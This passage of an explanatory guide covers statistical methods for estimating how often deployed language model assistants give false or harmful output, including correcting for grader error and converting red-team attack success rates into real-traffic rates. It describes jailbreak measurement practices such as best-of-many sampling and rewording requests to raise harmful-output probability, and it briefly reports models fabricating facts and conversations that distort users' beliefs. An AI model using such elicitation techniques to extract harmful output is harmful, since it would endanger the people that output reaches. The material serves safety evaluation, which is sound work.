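Dividing by 0.83, as in the correction, gives 0.46 percentage points. The interval is therefore 3.2% plus or minus 0.9 points, or about 2.3% to 4.1%.

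That interval treats the grader's sensitivity and specificity as known exactly. Small errors in the specificity matter a great deal:

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | 2.0% |
| 0.98 | 3.2% |
| 0.99 | 4.4% |

Changing the specificity by one percentage point moves the estimate by more than the whole sampling margin. Sensitivity matters less. The corrected rate would be 3.7% at a sensitivity of 0.75 and 2.9% at 0.95. The fund therefore needs to validate the grader as carefully as it collects the sample.

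### How accurate hallucination graders are

For *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) had people label 800 responses from real chatbot conversations held in 2023. The labelers found hallucinations in 251 responses (31.4%), and the researchers then asked six open-weight models to find them. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports a similar check of Vectara's FaithJudge on summaries. The table converts the published results for FaithJudge and three of the six models into sensitivity and specificity. The last column shows what share each grader would flag at the fund's failure rate.

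| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flag rate if 3.2% of answers are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithJudge, on summaries | 81% | 87% | 15% |
| Qwen-3-32B, on conversations | 65% | 83% | 19% |
| Gemma-3-27B, on conversations | 72% | 72% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B, on conversations | 28% | 92% | 8% |

Qwen-3-32B flagged 32.0% of the 800 responses, almost exactly the true rate, but only because its 94 false alarms happened to nearly cancel its 89 misses. On an assistant that rarely fails, the same grader would overstate the failure rate almost sixfold.

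None of these graders comes close to the 0.98 specificity in the pension example. They may do better on ordinary traffic than on these tests. FaithJudge's test set consists of articles on which other detectors had disagreed, and the models Ren and colleagues tested are small by current standards. But FaithJudge's prompt also included nine other human-annotated summaries of the same article, which most graders don't get. Without such examples, the graders in the same paper averaged below 78% balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) across four datasets.

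Other studies report much higher agreement between model graders and people. In *HALP* (2026), a GPT-4 grader matched the human consensus on 97% of 200 answers about images. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 82.4% of claims and with a second, who labelled different claims, on 94.1%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter rule about overstatement.

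Overall agreement is a poor measure of a grader when failures are rare. A grader that passed every answer from the fund's assistant would agree with a perfect specialist 96.8% of the time. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) describes a detector that scored 86% to 90% accuracy on replies from mental-health chatbots by flagging nothing. In the same study, GPT graders missed 90.7% of the hallucinations in one dataset and 98.4% in another. A fund that borrowed a published sensitivity from a different subject area could be wrong by a factor of ten.

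The human labels contain mistakes too. Ren and colleagues' three annotators agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) reports that two models agreed with each other but not with the human label on about 9% of examples. After people reviewed disputed labels, Gemini's measured accuracy on one dataset rose by 8.5 points to 96.2%. This procedure probably overstates the models' accuracy, because reviewers would not see errors that the models shared with the original annotators.

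Label errors can distort the fund's estimate. Suppose the specialist overlooks a false statement in 1% of the responses labelled sound. The grader will correctly flag most of those responses, but the analyst will count the flags as false alarms. The measured specificity then falls from 0.98 to about 0.972, which lowers the corrected rate from 3.2% to 2.2%.

### False alarms in the GPT-5.5 tests

The correction treats a grader's errors on acceptable answers as random, but they can cluster on one kind of request, such as the permitted translations that were wrongly flagged and lowered GPT-5.5's "hate" score. A validation set without translation requests would have missed these false positives, so the correction would have left them in the estimate.

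OpenAI suspects another false alarm in its tests for deceptive behavior, where GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 on conversations representative of ChatGPT use. OpenAI removes identifying details from conversations before using them in these tests, and it believes this step may cause false positives, possibly to a different extent for each model. It doesn't explain how, and it hadn't confirmed the suspicion when it published the system card. One possibility is that a grader marks a name or date in the answer as fabricated because it can't find that detail in the altered conversation.

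The pension fund could have the same problem if it strips salaries from its logs to protect members' privacy, because a correct pension calculation may then look like an invented figure. An analyst who reads a few dozen flagged responses should notice a pattern like this, and can then change the grading instructions or use a separate specificity for those requests.

### Adding the validation set to the interval

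To measure the grader's error rates, the fund has a specialist label another 600 responses, drawn at random, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The specialist finds 19 false answers. The grader flagged 16 of those 19 and 12 of the other 581, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.84 and its estimated specificity is 0.98.

Lee and colleagues give a variance for the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty in both estimates. Let f be the flagged rate among n responses, r the corrected rate, Se the sensitivity estimated from m₁ false responses and Sp the specificity estimated from m₀ sound ones. Translated into failure rates, their formula is

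variance = [f(1 − f) ÷ n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

The terms in the bracket come from the log sample, the specificity and the sensitivity, in that order. For the fund, the margin grows from 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points, and the interval becomes about 1.4% to 4.9%. The specificity term contributes 60% of the variance. Even if the model graded unlimited further responses, the margin would shrink only to 1.5 points.

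Lee and colleagues also add small adjustments for limited samples, which this calculation leaves out. In their simulations with 1,000 graded responses and 200 human labels, the full method's intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw scores almost never did, except at the few values where the grader's two kinds of error canceled.

The analyst can narrow the interval by choosing which responses to label. Lee and colleagues' rule of thumb suggests labeling about one false response for every seven or eight sound ones here, which would require far more false responses than the 19 in the random sample. These are hard to find, and if the analyst picks them from the responses the grader has flagged, the grader will appear to catch every false response.

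### Combining human labels with the grader's

With 600 random human labels, the analyst could ignore the grader and report 19 out of 600, or 3.2%, with a margin of error of 1.4 points, which is a narrower interval than the corrected grader gives. Lee and colleagues show that the correction improves on human labels alone only if the grader is accurate enough, and that the accuracy needed depends on the failure rate. A grader that is right 90% of the time on both false and sound answers helps only when between 17% and 83% of answers are false. At the fund's rate, a grader would have to be right about 97% of the time on both. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone.

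Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it to give valid intervals without assumptions about how the model makes its predictions. The analyst takes the flag rate in the large sample and adjusts it by the grader's average error in the labelled one:

estimate = flag rate in the large sample + (share labelled false by the specialist − share flagged by the grader in the labelled sample)

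In the fund's labelled sample, the grader flagged 28 responses and the specialist found 19 false, so the estimate is 4.67% + (19 − 28) ÷ 600, or 3.2%.

This can still be worse than using the human labels alone, because a poor grader adds noise. *PPI++* (2023) introduces a version that adapts to the grader's quality. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it in a form that becomes, for failure rates,

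estimate = share labelled false by the specialist + λ × (flag rate in the large sample − flag rate in the labelled sample)

The analyst chooses the weight λ that minimizes the variance. Setting λ to 0 leaves out the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. For the fund, the best weight is about 0.47.

| Method, using the same 600 labels | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 3.2% | ±1.8 points |
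| Original prediction-powered inference | 3.2% | ±1.5 points |
| Human labels alone | 3.2% | ±1.4 points |
| PPI++ | 3.2% | ±1.1 points |

The estimates agree because the invented grader flags the same share of both samples. PPI++ gives the narrowest interval, and the fund would need almost 1,000 human labels to match it without the grader.

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled responses to come from the same traffic as the rest. Suppose the fund had built a validation set of half false answers and half sound ones. The grader would flag 43.5% of that set when 50% is false, so the original prediction-powered method would add 6.5 points to the flag rate and arrive at 11.2%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 3.2%, because it uses the grader's error rates on false and sound answers separately. It is the better choice for a specially built set, provided that the grader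 has the same error rates on that set as on the traffic.

### Reusing a validation set

Fiedler tested whether a grader's error rates can be measured once and used for every model. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B graded two smaller models' answers to exam questions. Fiedler summarises a grader's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is the denominator of the correction. This value is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses.

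| Grader quality on biology answers | Answers by Gemma 3 12B | Answers by Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Each grader was much better at judging one model's answers than the other's. In one comparison that used the same error rates for both models, the corrected results put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. The gap was much smaller on mathematics questions, where the Gemma grader scored 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other. The correction is most dangerous when the grader is weak, because it then divides by a small number, which magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. The fund should label a new random sample whenever it changes the assistant's model, even if the grader stays the same.

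### Responses from the same conversation

All the intervals so far assume independent responses, which is reasonable if each response comes from a different conversation. If the analyst takes several responses from each conversation, the sample contains less information than the same number of independent responses would, as with repeated runs of one prompt.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for this situation. For a failure rate, let s be 1 for a failed response and 0 for a sound one, with average s̄. Then

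clustered standard error = √[(ordinary standard error)² + (1 ÷ n²) × sum over pairs i ≠ j in the same cluster of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

If responses in a conversation tend to fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In Miller's data from real models, clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but by only 1.10 on RACE-H. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does these calculations.

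Suppose the fund's 3,000 responses were 750 conversations of four responses each, with a correlation of 0.3 between flags in the same conversation. The variance would be 1 + 3 × 0.3, or 1.9, times as large as for independent responses. If we again treat the grader's error rates as known, the interval would widen from 2.3%–4.1% to about 2.0%–4.5%. If all four responses in a conversation always passed or failed together, the sample would give only as much information as 750 independent responses, and the margin of error would be twice that for 3,000 independent responses.

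### When failures are few or absent

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors is unreliable when the count is small. For 2 failures in 300 responses, it gives an interval from −0.3% to 1.6%, which includes impossible negative rates. The exact binomial method avoids this because it includes only true rates compatible with the count. Its upper limit, 2.4%, is the rate at which 2 or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit, 0.08%, is the rate at which 2 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. For the fund's 140 flags in 3,000, the two methods give nearly the same interval for the flag rate, 3.9% to 5.5% with the exact method and 3.9% to 5.4% with the simpler one.

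With no failures at all, the ordinary standard error is zero, which would suggest complete certainty. Suppose the fund checks 3,000 responses for harmful output and finds none. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean responses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives

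p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, zero failures in 3,000 responses support at most the claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, the fund would need about 300,000 responses with no failures, which is 15 days of its traffic. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 1 in 630.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues object that intervals like Miller's don't account for prior knowledge. A Bayesian analyst could count 3,000 clean responses from an earlier version of the assistant as evidence and reduce the limit to about 1 in 2,000. The new limit is only as reliable as the assumption that the two versions fail equally often.

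The rule also holds only if the grader catches every failure. With a grader sensitivity of 0.85, the fund would need about 353,000 responses to support the 1-in-100,000 claim. Even if 300,000 responses were all harmless, a grader with a specificity of 0.98 would flag about 6,000 of them, and a specialist who spent one minute on each would need 100 hours to confirm that none was a real failure.

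## Turning red-team results into a rate for rare harmful output

Few operators will check 300,000 responses to show that harmful output is rarer than 1 in 100,000. Red-teamers find harmful output much faster by writing or selecting prompts likely to make a model break its policy. They then report an attack success rate, the share of those prompts that succeed. The invented pension fund's analyst has a red-team report with a success rate of 6%. The analyst can't enter that figure directly into the worksheet, because it doesn't account for how often members send such prompts. As *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes, finding an input that causes a failure doesn't establish how often the failure occurs.

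### What an attack success rate counts

The name "attack success rate" is misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, because the rate is usually the share of goals that testers achieved, not the share of attempts that worked. A goal is one piece of disallowed content that the testers want from the model. They may try for it many times and count it as achieved if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula used earlier for false claims. With p at 1%, that chance is about 10% for 10 attempts, 40% for 50 and 98% for 392.

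A published comparison of two attack methods gave the newer method a success rate of 89% and the older one 31%. The newer method's figure counted the best of 392 responses to each prompt, while the older method's used a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these figures can't be used to tell which method is more effective. They took 160 unmodified prompts from another study and sent each to a small Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature. When they counted the best of the 50 responses, 83% of the prompts succeeded, compared with the 31% that the original study reported for single responses. The best of the 17 specialised attack methods in the original study had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

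For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) went much further and sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests:

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one greedy response each | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
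| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request that produces harmful output once in 10,000 runs has a 63% chance of counting towards the last column, so the 74% doesn't mean that Llama usually complies. A request that never produces harmful output would have the same chance if the judge wrongly marked one in 10,000 safe responses as harmful, so judge errors may explain part of the increase.

### Comparing two success rates

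Chouldechova and colleagues set out what has to match before a difference between two success rates says anything about the systems:

| What must match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| The definition of success | One team counts any answer that isn't a refusal, another only usable instructions |
| The mix of goals | One team's prompts ask for content that the policy permits |
| The conditions | One team tests the bare model, another the full product with its filters |
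| The counting rule | One team uses the best of many responses, another a single response |
| The judge's error rates | The judge raises more false alarms on one system's answers |

Problems with the prompts can be hard to spot from a summary. When the team read ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published test, only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbids. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answers all ten would have an attack success rate of 100% in that category without being especially unsafe.

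Using the same judge for both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, because its sensitivity and specificity can differ between them, as they did for the exam graders described earlier. In one of the team's examples, two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates average 46% and 60%.

Many red-team exercises aim only to show that a failure is possible. Their results are still useful in an FMEA because they can reveal a failure mode that nobody had thought to put on the worksheet, even if they can't supply its occurrence rating.

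### Challenging and representative prompts

The GPT-5.5 system card shows how far a success rate can be from the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI tested the model on challenging prompts built around conversations that earlier models had handled badly. It says of these prompts, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." In the harassment category, 82.2% of outputs were acceptable, so 17.8% broke the policy. On representative prompts, drawn from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated the rate at the 0.056% of conversation turns mentioned earlier, about 320 times lower. At the fund's 20,000 responses a day, the first rate would produce 3,560 violations and the second about 11.

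Selecting prompts by past failure can by itself make the measured failure rate much higher than the overall rate. In the earlier example, 4% of prompts fail 80% of the time and the rest never fail, so the overall rate is 3.2%. If a tester collects the prompts that failed and sends them to the same model again, 80% of the responses will be failures, which is 25 times the overall rate even though the model hasn't changed.

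Such a test can also exaggerate the difference between an old model and its replacement. A new model that fails just as often, but on different prompts, would look much better on a set of prompts that the old model failed. This may have happened when OpenAI updated GPT-5 to handle sensitive conversations better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance included cases that existing models had handled poorly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports the change on both challenging tests and real traffic. The fourth column below is calculated from the second and third.

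| Topic | Inadequate responses on the test, before | After | Reduction on the test | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The test and the traffic agree well on self-harm, but on the other two topics the test shows a larger improvement than users got.

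Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked how well challenging prompts predict changes in production. For types of disallowed content whose rate in production changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5-series models, scores on challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, while estimates from representative prompts did so 92% of the time.

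The team also tried to convert scores on the challenging prompts into rates. They fitted a line to the scores and production rates of earlier models, on logarithmic scales, and used it to predict the rates for GPT-5.4. Representative prompts gave better predictions in six of nine categories, though the researchers work at OpenAI and were testing their own method against this baseline. The converted scores gave better predictions in the other three, which suggests that they carry some information. The fund couldn't repeat this, because it would need both scores and production rates for several earlier versions of its assistant.

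### Multiplying by exposure

Without such a history, an analyst can estimate the rate by combining the success rate with the share of real traffic that resembles the test:

rate = share of traffic that resembles the test × success rate on it

Suppose that 1 in 5,000 requests to the pension assistant seeks the disallowed content, and that 6% of those succeed, as in the red-team report:

0.0002 × 0.06 = 0.000012

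That is 1 response in about 83,000. The assistant gives 7.3 million responses a year, so the fund should expect about 88 harmful ones.

This is the weighted sum from earlier with two strata, and it sets the failure rate for ordinary requests to zero. The true rate may be higher, because a model can produce harmful output in reply to an innocent question. If that happened once in 100,000 ordinary responses, it would add 73 harmful outputs a year and nearly double the total.

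The share of requests and the success rate must also use the same unit. If the 6% were the fraction of goals achieved within ten attempts, the success rate for a single attempt would be only about 0.6%, assuming the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Using that rate would lower the estimate from 88 harmful outputs a year to about 9.

OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that 0.07% of weekly users send such messages. Using the share of users in a calculation about messages would therefore overstate the rate sevenfold. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages show possible suicidal thoughts or intent. In its challenging test, 9% of responses to such messages fell short of its standards. Multiplying the two figures suggests that about 1 in 22,000 of all messages gets a response that falls short. That is probably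 too high, because most of those messages would be easier to handle than the ones in the test. It also includes responses that fall short of OpenAI's standards without being harmful.

### Uncertainty about the share

In most cases the share is harder to pin down than the success rate. Say the fund's red team sent 300 prompts and 18 succeeded, and the analyst found four requests for disallowed content in one day's 20,000. The 95% intervals give these ranges:

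| Invented example | Estimate | 95% interval | Harmful outputs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (18 of 300) | 6% | 3.3% to 8.7% | 48 to 127 |
| Share of traffic (4 of 20,000) | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 24 to 224 |

Each row changes one quantity and keeps the other at its estimate. Sending more red-team prompts would narrow only the smaller range. Searching a month of requests would help more. If the share of relevant requests stayed the same, the search would find about 120 of them and reduce the margin of error on the share to roughly 18% in either direction.

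Sampling error adds uncertainty to the estimate, and so does deciding which requests resemble the test. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change its figures for such rare conversations. Even the clinicians who rated the model's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Retries and adaptation

The number of requests for disallowed content depends on how often people retry. Someone with a 6% chance per attempt has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If all 1,460 such requests in a year came from different people who each tried once, the fund's assistant would produce about 88 harmful outputs. If each person kept trying until they succeeded, there would be 1,460 harmful outputs and about 24,000 requests. The success rate per request would still be 6%, but requests for disallowed content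 would rise from 1 in 5,000 of all requests to about 1 in 300. The analyst should therefore count these requests in the logs, including retries, rather than estimate their share from the number of people likely to misuse the assistant.

The probability of harmful output also depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. Rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about 1 in a million with the original wording to 19% with the most harmful rewording. A red team that tried only the original wording would have recorded that request as safe.

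Success rates can also jump when users share prompts that work. If 50 people a day copied a prompt that succeeds half the time, the fund's model would produce 25 harmful outputs a day and pass its expected total for the year within four days. A red-team result covers only the attacks the testers knew about, so the analyst should revise the estimate when new ones appear.

### Forecasting from the ten worst prompts

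A red team may find no failures at all, although a much larger number of users would. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast the risk from a small test by using how close each prompt came to causing a failure. For each test prompt, they first estimate the elicitation probability p, its chance of producing the harmful output when the model answers it repeatedly. They then convert it into a score:

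score = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a riskier prompt. The double logarithm spreads out the very small probabilities, and any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar extremes, suggests that the highest scores will often follow a simple pattern. If S is the share of prompts that score above a given level, then near the top of the range

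ln S = a × score + b

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In a deployment with n prompts, the riskiest should be roughly the 1-in-n prompt, so they set S to 1/n and solve:

score of the riskiest prompt = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

The published formula has ln n − b, which seems to be a slip.

Suppose the fund tests 1,000 prompts. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the tenth riskiest 0.01%, with the other eight on a line between them. The fit gives a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4, and extending it gives these forecasts:

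| Prompts in the invented example | Score of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 5.4% |

These figures describe the single riskiest prompt, and the failure rate is much lower because nearly all prompts are safer. To forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in n responses, Jones and colleagues draw n elicitation probabilities from the measured distribution and its forecast tail, then compute

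1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

An analyst who needs a rate could take the average of the same draws.

The team tested the method on Claude models, using prompts another model had written to elicit dangerous chemical and biological information. From 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, or 86% when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

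The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average, or more than 3,000-fold. Most of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was always below two percentage points. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful output were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

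Most of those tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled each prompt at least 100 times and searched the responses for a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. With this approach, the fund would need thousands of responses per prompt to measure probabilities as low as 0.01%, although it could stop sampling early on prompts that are clearly not among the ten riskiest.

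The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers, and the team didn't study shifts in the kinds of prompts users send. A forecast from red-team prompts therefore applies to a larger number of similar prompts. The fund would still have to multiply it by those prompts' share of traffic.

Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful output instead of the chance of one fixed sentence. Using 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, they reliably predicted the worst case among the other 70%. This test was fairly easy because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split would put versions of the same request in both.

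### Oversampling risky traffic

Random sampling easily misses very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations and so has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. They suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting for the resulting bias. This differs from red-teaming because the requests are real and the analyst knows how much more heavily each kind was sampled.

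Suppose a classifier flags 20 of the fund's 20,000 daily requests as risky, including all four that seek disallowed content. The analyst grades 2,000 flagged responses, collected over 100 days, and finds 24 harmful ones, or 1.2%. Flagged requests make up 0.1% of traffic, so they contribute

0.001 × 0.012 = 0.000012

to the overall rate. This is again 88 harmful outputs a year, with a margin of error of about 35. A simple random sample would need about two million responses to reach the same precision.

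That margin leaves out the 99.9% of traffic that the classifier didn't flag. If the analyst also grades 3,000 unflagged responses and finds nothing harmful, then by the rule of three, the rate there could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or about 7,300 harmful outputs a year. One harmful output among the 3,000 would raise the estimate from 88 to about 2,500. Oversampling therefore works well only if the analyst has good evidence that the classifier catches nearly all the risky requests. The fund could get some of that evidence by having an automatic grader screen a much larger unflagged sample and a specialist check the responses it flags.

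The same correction, called importance sampling, works for any uneven sample. The analyst weights each failure by how common its prompt is in real traffic divided by how common it is in the sample, then divides the sum of the weights by the number of responses. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a small number of initial runs to learn which inputs a model tends to fail on, then samples more of those inputs and reweights the results. The estimated failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 even among models with over 99.9% accuracy.

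Angell and colleagues apply the idea to the model's answers to a single prompt. They sample from an altered version of the model that produces harmful output more often, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates were as good as those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to measure probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's parameters, so the fund couldn't use it on a vendor's closed model.

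*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement by estimating the probability of a rare failure in stages. The method keeps the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, generates similar prompts, and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of two thresholds and a fifth of the final group fail, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. The team studied excessively long and repetitive answers this way, with as few as 200 responses per estimate. Their prompts come from a mathematical procedure that picks words at random, not from users. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using the probabilities to compare models under the same conditions, not to estimate how often a deployed model fails.

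## Sampling production logs

An operator that keeps logs can measure its model's failure rate by grading a random sample of real responses and taking the share that fail. The sample has roughly the same mix of tasks, languages and users as the traffic, so the operator doesn't have to write prompts or guess how common each kind of request is. If the operator samples some responses more heavily, the estimate is still sound as long as every response had a known, non-zero chance of selection.

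### Drawing the sample

The analyst first writes down which traffic is eligible: the dates, the product, the system configuration and any exclusions. The invented pension fund's assistant gives 600,000 responses in a 30-day month. The analyst should exclude questions that staff typed in to test it, because members never see the answers. Williams and colleagues also excluded employee traffic when they measured GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT, and they used a two-week window that began a week after launch.

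The simplest design gives every response the same chance of selection. The grader reads the conversation up to that point but judges only the selected response. Some analysts instead pick a conversation at random and then one response from it, which gives responses in long conversations too little weight. Suppose half of the fund's conversations had one response and half had seven, with failure rates of 1% in the short conversations and 3.5% in the long ones. Seven-eighths of all responses would come from the long conversations, so the true rate would be 3.2%, but picking one response per conversation would give about 2.3%. The analyst can correct this by weighting each selected response by the number of responses in its conversation.

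Weights also allow extra draws from strata that matter. If π is the chance that a response had of entering the sample, the response stands for 1 ÷ π responses in the log, and

rate = (sum of 1 ÷ π over failed responses) ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ π over all graded responses)

The fund grades 800 of the month's 510,000 English responses and 800 of its 90,000 Spanish ones. Each English response stands for 637.5 and each Spanish one for 112.5. With 22 false answers in English and 45 in Spanish, the rate is

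(22 × 637.5 + 45 × 112.5) ÷ 600,000 ≈ 3.2%

The image-sharing site Pinterest uses such weights every day to estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules. The sampling problem is the same as for language model output, although users wrote the posts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site samples posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a classifier's risk score. A small constant added to the score keeps every post's chance of selection above zero. The score affects only that chance, and a language model then labels the sampled posts. This method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels.

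Relying too heavily on the risk score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling by the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but sampling by its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling by the score itself. With the fourth power, a violation with a very low score had a tiny chance of selection, and so a very large weight if selected.

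### Two-phase sampling

In two-phase sampling, a cheap classifier scores every response, and people then grade random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged ones. Suppose the fund's classifier flags 2% of a month's responses as possibly false:

| Invented example, one month | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 12,000 | 588,000 | 600,000 |
| Graded by a specialist | 400 | 980 | 1,380 |
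| Found false | 200 | 22 | 222 |
| Responses that each graded one stands for | 30 | 600 | – |
| Estimated false responses | 6,000 | 13,200 | 19,200 |

The estimated rate is 19,200 ÷ 600,000, or 3.2%. An analyst who graded only flagged responses would report 1.0%. The classifier missed the other 13,200 false answers, so grading more flagged responses would not reveal them. The 22 failures in the unflagged sample account for 69% of the estimate, and one more would have raised the rate by 0.1 percentage points.

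Nearly all the uncertainty also comes from the unflagged responses. The margin of error is 0.9 points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 1,380 responses. Grading about 90 flagged and 1,290 unflagged responses would reduce the margin to 0.8 points. The classifier is the main limitation, because it catches only 31% of the false answers. A classifier that caught 90% while flagging 5% of traffic could reduce the margin to about 0.4 points with the same amount of grading.

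*Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A small model removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, and a larger one graded the rest. In a separate check, the small model kept almost 90% of the conversations that had a moderate or severe problem, or a risk factor such as a vulnerable user. The published rates may therefore be about a tenth too low, although the small model may have missed some kinds of problems more often than others.

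A classifier's score contains more information than a yes-or-no flag. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) uses a small labelled subset to estimate the probability of a violation at each score. It then averages those probabilities over all items to estimate the overall rate, and calculates an upper bound that has a 97.5% probability of exceeding the true rate.

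If a language model does the second-phase grading, its sensitivity and specificity may differ between flagged and unflagged responses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore estimates the judge's errors separately in each stratum, then combines the strata's failure rates, weighting each by its share of traffic.

### What logs leave out

A random sample represents only the traffic in the log. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's coding product Codex, and the API, which developers use to build models into their own products. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, which their software couldn't process. They describe their rates as most representative of the remaining traffic.

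Other logs may also lack deleted chats and requests that a filter blocked. The likely directions of bias below are inferences, since few operators can measure what they didn't keep:

| Missing traffic | Likely effect on the measured rate |
|---|---|
| Users who opted out | Too low for harmful output if people opt out before raising sensitive subjects; unclear for hallucination |
| Temporary or deleted chats | Too low for harmful output for the same reason, and too low for both if users delete chats that went wrong |
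| Enterprise customers | Too high for harmful output if requests at work seldom invite it; unclear for hallucination |
| API traffic | Too low if developers' products have weaker filters or instructions |
| Conversations with attachments | Too low for hallucination if the model misreads long files; too high if the files usually supply the answer |
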